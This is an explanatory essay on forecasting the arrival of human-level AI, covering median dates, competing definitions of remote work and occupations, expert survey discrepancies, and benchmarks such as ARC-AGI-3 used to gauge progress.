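# Forecasting the first human-level AI: how to reach and defend a median date

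## What a median arrival date says

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. Companies, governments and researchers use them to judge how long they have to prepare, and the forecasts differ by decades. One kind of forecast is for human-level AI, a system that can do all remote cognitive work (paid work a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection) at a stated level of human performance and a stated price. Forecasters usually give a median date, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will have arrived.

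### A probability for every year

The evidence does not settle the year, so a careful forecaster assigns a probability to each year in which the first human-level AI might arrive, and to the possibility that it never will. These probabilities add up to 100% and form a probability distribution. The table below gives invented numbers for an imaginary forecaster at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that human-level AI first exists in this period | Chance that it exists by the end of the period |
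|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 11% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 5% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 64% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 80% |
| 2046–2060 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2060 | 4% | 94% |
| Never | 6% | – |

The right-hand column gives the figures that forecasters quote most. The 10% point falls at the end of 2027, the 50% point (the median) at the end of 2031 and the 90% point at the end of 2060. The forecaster's 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point and is 33 years wide here.

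The median year can differ from the most likely year, which statisticians call the mode. In the table, the mode is 2028, with a 16% chance, while the median year, 2031, has only 5%. Arrival near the median can also be unlikely. Our imaginary forecaster sees only about one chance in six that human-level AI arrives in 2030, 2031 or 2032. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2031, so that outcome alone would be little evidence of whether the forecast was good.

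Real forecasts are skewed the same way, since the event cannot come before tomorrow but can come arbitrarily late. In *Broad timelines*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) gives the example of a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked at 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this as "4 years", because almost everyone would hear "between three and five". Kokotajlo put 10% on arrival within one year and another 10% on arrival more than 25 years away.

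Newspapers have already confused the mode with the median. The AI Futures Project published a scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, and the following winter several newspapers reported that its forecast had slipped. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project objected that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old most likely year with a different kind of figure, the output of a model with every input set to its median value. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. That is a real delay, but nobody at the project had been confident of 2027.

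A third summary, the mean date, is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that human-level AI never arrives, as the LessWrong post *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* points out. The median is still a finite date as long as that chance is below one half.

That chance also matters when comparing conditional forecasts, which rest on a stated assumption, with unconditional ones. Suppose the imaginary forecaster raised "never" from 6% to 30% and lowered the chance of every date in proportion. The median would move from the end of 2031 to the end of 2037, but the median *on the assumption that human-level AI arrives at some point* would stay in the middle of 2031. Two people can therefore agree on the conditional median and disagree by years about the unconditional one.

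The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks separately whether AI will come to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and, if so, when. Its superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, typically gave an 80% chance that it would, and a median year of 2047 if it did. Together, those answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%), not 50%. A median date can also depend on assumptions about the state of the world. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of researchers, asked its respondents to assume that science would go on "without major negative disruption". Its dates are therefore somewhat too early for anyone who thinks a great war or a long halt to research is possible.

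### Which event the date is for

Even two unconditional medians may not be comparable, because people attach them to different events. A median might refer to when a company has a trained system in its laboratory, when it puts the system on sale, when other firms adopt it and reorganize their work around it, or when productivity, employment or growth changes across the economy. Each of these events may come years after the one before.

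*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), draws nearly the same distinctions but treats sale and adoption as a single stage, deployment. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser and more popular name for roughly what human-level AI means here.) Their historical example is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They doubt that AI will take as long, because companies can distribute software almost at once. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. The gap between AGI's arrival and its economic effects is still large enough that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

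The median date for human-level AI refers to when such a system first exists in the laboratory. Evidence about technical progress bears most directly on this event, whereas forecasts of adoption also require guesses about law, prices, management and public opinion. However, outsiders might not know when the event happens, because the developer could keep the system private for months. Even its makers might disagree about the date, because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, controlled tests may not establish whether the system has such broad abilities.

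Human-level AI is defined by its ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A human-level system that few firms adopted would not be transformative, and a system that doubled the pace of science might be transformative even if it still failed at some ordinary office jobs.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. But AI Impacts (2014), a research group, observed that a machine at least as good as a person at *every* skill will in practice be far better at many of them, so the first human-level system is likely to look superhuman in places. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026),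 Ord suggests that an extraordinarily intelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, with more raw ability than anyone in the firm but none of the practical experience, relationships or trust that a senior post requires. He guesses that it might take anywhere from six months to 20 years before the system could do such jobs. If he is right, very high intelligence could come before the ability to do all remote work, and a forecast date for one would be a poor estimate of the date for the other.

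### How today's systems work

Most leading systems start from a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. For each token, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is, then uses this to assign a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, a company runs the network on an enormous amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. The resulting language model can continue almost any text and has learned many facts and patterns.

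Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answer. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* contrasts them with running a café, where a system learning by the same method would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it could run one at a profit. This difference partly explains why models have advanced faster in code and mathematics than in much other work.

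A model on its own only produces output. To use it for tasks, developers add software that passes its requests to tools, such as opening a page or running a program, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. The model and this software together make an agent.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Benchmarks become less useful over time because, according to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the ceiling of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and test questions get into training data. Researchers also can't tell from a perfect score how many harder benchmarks a model would still have to master before it could do all human work.

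In December 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Working as agents, alone or in large teams, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. By the summer AI had also disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord found the result impressive because it linked two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Reliability has been a weaker point. In July, Ord expected that summer's models to make at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation.

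### Measuring AI by paid work

One reason to measure such systems by jobs is that earlier yardsticks misled the people who chose them. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a chess program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but its skill was useless for other tasks without substantial reprogramming.

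Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed a broader measure in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He claimed that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted this as a practical goal for their field in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Nilsson argued for general systems with modest built-in abilities that could learn and be taught any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job.

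This led Nilsson to propose the "employment test" as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. In the passage that the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reprints, Nilsson measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs included paralegal, proofreader, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Three years later, the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) showed the same sample and gave its source, a public list of more than 1,500 jobs. To colleagues who might object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, Nilsson replied, "After all, humans do all of those things."

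The reply is slightly too simple, because only humanity as a whole does all of those things. MIRI doubted that any individual could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. To pass the test, one system must match a whole workforce. Nilsson's emphasis on learning makes the test less demanding, since a system might count as human-level if it could learn each job as a person does, without having every skill on the first day. The date depends heavily on whether "able to do the job" means able now or able after training.

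Nilsson's test at first required programs to perform the jobs. Later in the article, he required only that people have the *capability* to automate them, so the technology had to exist but didn't have to be in use. He made this change, which later forecasters kept, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

Surveys of AI researchers later used a similar measure, called high-level machine intelligence. One early version, which Sarma and colleagues quote, required machines to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was based on an earlier survey's and was intended to capture the common notion of human-level AI. By the time of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the definition still measured paid work but covered every task, done "better and more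 cheaply than human workers", and respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption".

More recent forecasts have left out physical labour. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each gave a distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. At least half of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, from housekeeping to engine assembly, require physical presence, so a system could meet the newer standard and still fail the employment test by a wide margin. Ord pointed out in discussion with readers that the 99% threshold can also make the forecast depend on how hard the last 1% of jobs are to replace, including any that people reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

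## Deciding what work the AI must be able to do

A forecast for human-level AI needs a definition that states which work counts, how much of that work the system must be able to do, how much training it may have first, how much it may cost, and who decides whether it has passed. Forecasters have made these choices very differently, and some of them change the forecast date by years, even among people who agree about the technology.

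### Which work counts

Robots have lagged behind software, so several recent forecasts count only remote work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines this as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. To estimate how much of the economy that covers, one of its analysts had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model labelled about 34% of them as remote.

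Counting whole occupations gives a lower figure. GPT-4o labeled all five of the most important tasks as remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in only 18%. But in an earlier study that Epoch AI compares with its own, the economists Dingel and Neiman concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They used survey answers about working conditions to rule out jobs, such as those in which most people work outdoors every day. Epoch's analyst suspects that the results differ because Dingel and Neiman asked what people could do from home in a pandemic, when a video call could replace a visit to the doctor.

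What people could do from home also differs from what they do. WFH Research's *Updates September 2026* (2026) reports that Americans worked about 26% of their paid days from home in July 2026. "About a third of US work" is a fair shorthand for the target, though the share of wages may be closer to half.

A forecaster still has to choose between remote jobs and remote tasks. An architect who visits a building site every week doesn't have a fully remote job, so a forecast about fully remote jobs excludes all of the architect's work. A forecast about remote tasks includes the drawings and emails but not the visits. The remote-task target therefore covers more work and is probably a little harder to meet.

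A definition of human-level AI that leaves out physical work still describes a major event. Epoch AI calculates that automating remote work could double US output even if in-person work became a severe bottleneck, and could raise output more than tenfold if firms could easily substitute one kind of work for the other. Both figures assume that AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that about half of the displaced workers move to in-person work.

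### Three definitions compared

The most explicit definition, now about ten years old, comes from Luke Muehlhauser's study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He took the phrase "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and put a number on each vague part. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue with Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, Habryka used a much shorter definition from one of Cotra's slide decks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers using a third definition, mostly in the autumn of 2019.

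| | Muehlhauser | Habryka | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which work | Occupations on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list | Fully remote jobs that existed in 2023 | Tasks in the US Department of Labor's database |
| How much of it | 95% | 99% | More than 90% |
| Whom the AI must match | The median-skilled person paid to do the job | Not stated; the AI must be able to "replace" the job | Must beat the median person paid to do the task |
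| Training allowed | Six months or less | Not stated | Not stated |
| Highest cost | 10,000 times the human's | Not stated | Not stated |
| One system or many | One machine | "AI systems" | Machines "collectively" |
| Forecast | 70% interval of 10 to 120 years | Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years | Median of 2060 |

Muehlhauser's 95% threshold is lower than the 99% in the 2023 dialogue, but his list of occupations includes roofers and nurses. A machine that could do every remote job and nothing else would fall far short of 95%, so his definition requires very capable robots.

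His allowance for training doesn't specify who does the training. The developer might spend six months retraining the model for each occupation, which could mean hundreds of separate engineering projects. If the system instead learns on the job, as a new employee would, it has continual learning, a much greater achievement. AI Impacts used a looser standard in its survey questions about single tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not it chose to. By that standard, AI could be "able" to do a job before anyone had built a system that does it.

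The limit of 10,000 times the cost of a worker is very loose. A machine that costs $500,000 an hour could count as matching a worker who costs $50 an hour. No employer would buy it, but it would prove that a machine could do the work, and prices tend to fall. If the price fell tenfold every year (an invented rate), the machine would cost as much as the worker after four years. Two forecasters who agreed on every technical detail could then give dates four years apart because only one of them required the AI to be as cheap as a person.

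It also matters whether a single system must be able to do all the work. Under Zhang and colleagues' wording, a translation program, a tax program and several thousand others could qualify together, even if each could do only its own job. Such a collection would be economically important but poor evidence that a machine could learn an unfamiliar job.

Muehlhauser thought the right settings depended on the purpose. For effects on the job market, he suggested asking when machines could replace median workers in 70% of occupations, after at most a year of training and at the cost of a human worker. For the danger of losing control of AI, he suggested asking when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker in a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, after a month of training and at any cost. The second event could come well before the first.

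Forecasters who share a definition can still disagree. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered the same question with medians of about 2027, 2036 and 2063. Because they used the same definition, the 36 years between the first and last medians reflected different beliefs about AI rather than different definitions.

### The last few per cent

An invented example shows how much the percentage can matter. Suppose that the dates at which 500 remote occupations become automatable follow a normal distribution, centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of three years. Half of the occupations are then automatable by the start of 2030.

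On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the average, which is 3.8 years here, so 90% of the occupations are automatable by about 2034. The 99% point is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, in 2037. The highest of 500 random draws is about three standard deviations above the average, so the last occupation becomes automatable around 2039. Forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates up to nine years apart, depending on whether they require AI to be able to do most, 90%, 99% or all of the occupations.

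The gaps grow in proportion to the standard deviation:

| Standard deviation (invented) | 50% of occupations | 90% | 95% | 99% | The last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2032 | 2033 |
| 3 years | 2030 | 2034 | 2035 | 2037 | 2039 |
| 6 years | 2030 | 2038 | 2040 | 2044 | 2048 |

Which row is most accurate depends on how AI becomes able to do new jobs. If one general system can learn any office job from manuals and a few weeks of practice, AI will become able to do most occupations at nearly the same time, and the choice of percentage will hardly affect the forecast. If developers have to collect data and build tools for each occupation separately, the dates will be far apart, and a forecaster who requires "all" occupations could give a date a decade or more later than one who requires "90%".

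Real occupations may also not follow a bell curve. If the five hardest occupations in the example never became automatable, AI would never reach "all", but the date for 99% would still be 2037. Taken literally, "all" makes the forecast depend on the single hardest occupation, which is probably an unusual one. A forecaster would do better to read "all" as something like 99%, and to say whether that means 99% of occupations, workers or wages, since the last five occupations could employ a few hundred people or several million.

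In the middle row, the AI would be able to do half of the other occupations at least nine years before it could do the last one. Muehlhauser expected such a machine to be vastly superhuman at many or most of them by the time it could do the last. If the definition of human-level AI requires a high percentage of occupations, most of the consequences may come before the AI meets it.

The share of tasks AI can do can differ from the share of jobs it can do completely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI can do 90% of all tasks and that every job consists of 20 tasks. If the tasks it can't do are scattered at random, it can do every task in only 12% of jobs (0.9²⁰). If they are all concentrated in a tenth of the jobs, it can do every task in the other 90%. The real share is presumably somewhere in between.

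What happens to a job when AI can do most of it is hard to predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the remaining 10% could expand to fill the day while the worker becomes far more productive. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds the possibility that lawyers whose work is 90% automated have less to do, so firms need fewer of them. It also objects to treating a job as a checklist of tasks to cross off. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026), which draws on a July survey of 1,106 employed American adults, found AI taking over some tasks but cautioned that this does not necessarily displace the whole worker. A forecast based on tasks will tend to give an earlier date than one based on jobs, unless the first requires AI to do every task and the second every job.

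### Why "tasks" gave 2047 and "occupations" gave 2116

If one definition requires AI to do every task and another requires it to do every occupation, the two dates should be about the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

The median date can depend heavily on whether the AI must be able to do every task or every occupation. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 others the same about every *occupation*. It assigned the questions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

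The result was not a fluke of one year. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the two later surveys, sets out the medians from all three:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues do not know why this happens. One difference is that AI Impacts told only the people who got the tasks question to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain the gap only if the others expected a disaster or a ban to delay AI research by several decades, and read the question closely enough to include that delay in their answers. According to the LessWrong post, probably few did.

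The survey's name for the second milestone, "full automation of labor", may also have made respondents think of companies actually replacing their staff, even though the instructions for both questions said to consider only feasibility. They may have pictured tasks as desk work and occupations as sometimes requiring manual work, too.

Physical work can't be the whole explanation, though. AI Impacts asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Computer and mathematical work got the most answers (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). Many of these researchers thought that jobs much like their own, which people can largely do from a laptop, would be among the last.

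The examples that came first may have mattered more. Before the occupations question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. The tasks group instead gave dates for four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, and respondents expected most of the tasks on that list within ten years. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon will probably imagine a harder "everything" than someone who has just thought about laundry. The four tasks were also assigned at random, so the LessWrong post suggests checking whether people who saw harder ones gave later dates for all tasks. The post's best guess is only that the gap has something to do with what respondents imagined a "task" to be. It lists the possibility that they took the word to mean something narrow and well specified, whereas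 a job also includes responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks. Both explanations seem more plausible than an expected catastrophe, and both mean that the two groups were picturing different events.

The raw answers show how unsettled the respondents' views were. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The form of the question also had a large effect on the tasks forecast, with the 50% point 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities.

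The date of 2116 is especially fragile. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents who thought full automation of occupations by then almost impossible and another who thought it almost certain, so the median fell in the gap between them. Respondents who answered with probabilities gave none for dates more than 50 years away, so the later probabilities came from a fitted curve. When Adamczewski repeated the survey's usual method, it gave an implausible date of 2843 for an 80% chance of full automation of occupations.

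Changing the percentage seems to have affected researchers' forecasts less than changing the noun. The 2016 survey asked about "every task", and Zhang and colleagues recalculated its median as 2058. Their 2019 survey required only "more than 90%" of tasks, which should have made the forecast earlier, but the median was 2060. This is weak evidence, because different people answered three years later, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that rewording made much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own. Still, we would expect this result if respondents were reacting to a general impression of very advanced AI rather than to the exact threshold.

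Adamczewski gives the two questions equal weight and gets a combined median of 2073, though he is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. He also found that people report the 2047 figure far more often than the 2116 one. Neither question excludes physical work, so neither answer is a forecast for remote work, and anyone who quotes "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" should say which question the researchers were answering. The choice of respondents can matter as much as the choice of question. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in one of the project's forecasting surveys gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The project called these participants' timelines fairly aggressive.

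### Hard cases

Some jobs are hard to classify under any of these definitions. One example is a therapist who works by video and whose clients come to her because she is human. AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore any aspect of a task "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with jury service as the example. Under that rule, the clients' preference doesn't count, but the AI would still have to listen, remember and help as well as she does. One could test this by comparing how clients fare when they don't know who is treating them, if such a trial were ethical. Without the rule, the date would depend on people's attitudes to AI, which could change even if the AI didn't. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects some jobs that consist of talking to customers to erode as customers grow more comfortable dealing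 with AI.

A licensed engineer's signature raises a similar problem. If only a licensed person may sign off the drawings for a bridge, no AI can do the whole job until the law changes. Zhang and colleagues told respondents to leave out tasks that law or culture restricts to humans. For the bridge, it is sensible to leave out the signature but keep the checking that comes before it, so the AI must find errors in the drawings as reliably as the engineer does.

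Remote piloting is harder to classify. A person who flies a drone or operates a crane from another city works entirely through a computer and an internet connection, so Epoch's definition, read literally, counts this as remote work. If companies hired people to steer household robots from abroad, cleaning and cooking would also become remote jobs, and a forecast meant to exclude robotics would include it. A forecaster interested in cognitive work can avoid this by requiring that the work produce information, such as a document, a decision or a conversation, rather than the moment-by-moment movement of a machine. That rule would include planning a drone's route but exclude flying it.

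Another choice is whether to include jobs that do not exist yet. The 2023 dialogue excludes them by referring to *current* remote jobs, and Muehlhauser's definition also fixes the list. People who lose work to AI will look for work that AI still does badly. If each new job of that kind were added to the list, AI might not meet the definition for as long as people found anything useful to do. With a fixed list, though, AI could meet the definition while many people still earned a living in remote jobs that nobody had thought of in 2023, so the date is not a forecast of the end of human employment.

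The standard of human performance also needs a fixed date. An accountant who uses AI in 2026 gets through more work than one did in 2019, so comparing AI with people who already use it would raise the standard every year. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by setting the standard as the median person paid to do the task in 2019.

### Who decides

None of the three definitions specifies who decides whether an AI meets it, and the obvious judges disagree. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, according to the newsletter Latent Space. At the same launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research *intern* he had been waiting for. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panel agree that it has. A vote gives a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict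 partly what the panelists will think, and the panelists may take a year or two to be convinced.

In a direct test, employers in a random sample of occupations would compare the AI's work with that of ordinary paid staff, without knowing which was which. High thresholds require large samples. Suppose the system still couldn't do 10 of the 500 invented occupations, so it had reached 98%, not 99%. A random sample of 50 occupations would miss all ten about a third of the time, and the system would get a perfect score. The difference between 98% and 99% is about ten months in the three-year example, so a forecaster may reasonably decide that it isn't worth testing another hundred occupations.

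## Setting the bar at a median 15-year-old

Employers would hire a typical 15-year-old for very few remote jobs. She can't prepare a company's tax return, review a contract or maintain a database, and six months of training, the most that Muehlhauser's definition allows, probably wouldn't be enough to teach her. Nearly all the people who do these jobs today couldn't do them at 15 either, but they could already follow instructions, make sense of what they saw, remember what had happened the week before and improve with practice. A forecaster who sets the bar at a median 15-year-old is predicting when AI will have these abilities, and assumes that it can acquire expertise afterwards, as people do.

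Nilsson's preference for teachable systems reflects a similar idea. The bar also suits software because developers can copy a trained system. If an AI system took five years to train as an accountant, as a person might, a firm could run thousands of copies on the day the training ended. An AI that learned no faster than a teenager could therefore still matter a great deal. However, the median 15-year-old couldn't learn every remote job, however long she studied, so an AI exactly at her level might learn most remote occupations and still fall short of 99%.

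### Scoring like a 15-year-old or learning like one

The best-known tests of 15-year-olds come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Every few years its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests them in reading, mathematics and science. When the OECD tried PISA questions on GPT-4 in 2023, the model beat the average student in reading and science, but not in mathematics. Models have long since caught up in mathematics. They reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the 15-year-old level means scoring like a 15-year-old on school tests, AI has already passed it.

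A PISA score is decent evidence of how well a student learns, because she and her classmates have had roughly the same number of years of school and similar lessons. A student who did well after ten years of school will probably do well in the eleventh. This inference fails for a model trained on a large share of the world's text, because that text may include thousands of questions like those on the test. Testing whether the model learns like a 15-year-old requires giving it something new to learn.

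Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described this kind of learner to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He thinks the term AGI has misled people, because humans aren't AGIs in the usual sense. They have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, so they rely on continual learning. He imagined producing a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which would know little at first and then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Putting it to work would include a period of trial and error.

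Patel asked when a system that learns as well as a human might arrive, and Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He attached no probabilities to the range, so its midpoint, 2038, isn't a median. He also has a stake in the answer, since his company is betting on a different technical approach from its rivals'. Patel's question is close to the bar here, although the student Sutskever imagined is far brighter than the median 15-year-old.

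### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to list what a human-like mind needs, and it borrows from intelligence testing. Over the past century, psychologists gave people many different tests and worked out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Tests whose scores move together probably draw on the same underlying ability. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the resulting theory, adapts the human tests to AI and gives each ability 10 points. A system with 100 points would match a well-educated adult.

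| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

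The choice to weight every row equally makes the total a poor guide to employability. A system could score 90 without being able to store any lasting memories, and it would then be hopeless at any job it had to learn. The bar is also set at an adult's level. The battery's knowledge questions cover Iran's Guardian Council and the sculptural pose called contrapposto, and its mathematics includes calculus. A median 15-year-old would lose many of those points but get nearly all the points for long-term memory. She and GPT-5 could conceivably get similar totals for opposite reasons, so the individual rows are more informative than the total.

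In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and the editor Laura Hiscott sorted the advances needed to close these gaps into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the transformer. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a standard breakthrough. As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two original scores, so evidence on how the gaps have changed since GPT-5 has to come from other tests.

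### Finding one's way in an unfamiliar environment

New employees spend their first weeks working out how things are done, often without anyone explaining. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, built games that pose a small version of this problem. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of coloured cells with a handful of controls and several levels. Players aren't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, so they have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

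ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions people typically need by the number the AI needs, then squaring the result. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%, so trying everything at random scores almost nothing.

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gave both models less than half a per cent. By July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in the autumn several models came close to the maximum:

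| Model (2026) | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's December results. The score for Fable 5.2 is slightly above the 79% reported in November.

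The two columns differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's features also preserve its hidden reasoning and compress the older parts of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with those two features on, so much of what had looked like an inability to explore was the result of losing earlier reasoning and history.

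Models have nearly closed the gap with people on these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its memory features, the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. That median is a higher standard than it sounds, because it covers only the people who finished the level, and a game qualified if just two of ten members of the public completed it. A median 15-year-old would probably fail some of these games, but she would be far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, while GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

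There are two reasons to be careful about extending this result to jobs. First, developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but doesn't rule it out. Second, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while an office has unwritten rules that change, goals that colleagues disagree about, and actions that can't be undone. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

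### Seeing what is in the picture

Much remote work involves charts, screenshots, scanned forms and drawings. Before a language model can process an image, software usually cuts it into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the model then handles much like words. This conversion can preserve the fact that a photograph shows a bunch of keys but lose how many there are or which one is on top. The model can't recover those missing details by reasoning about the picture for longer.

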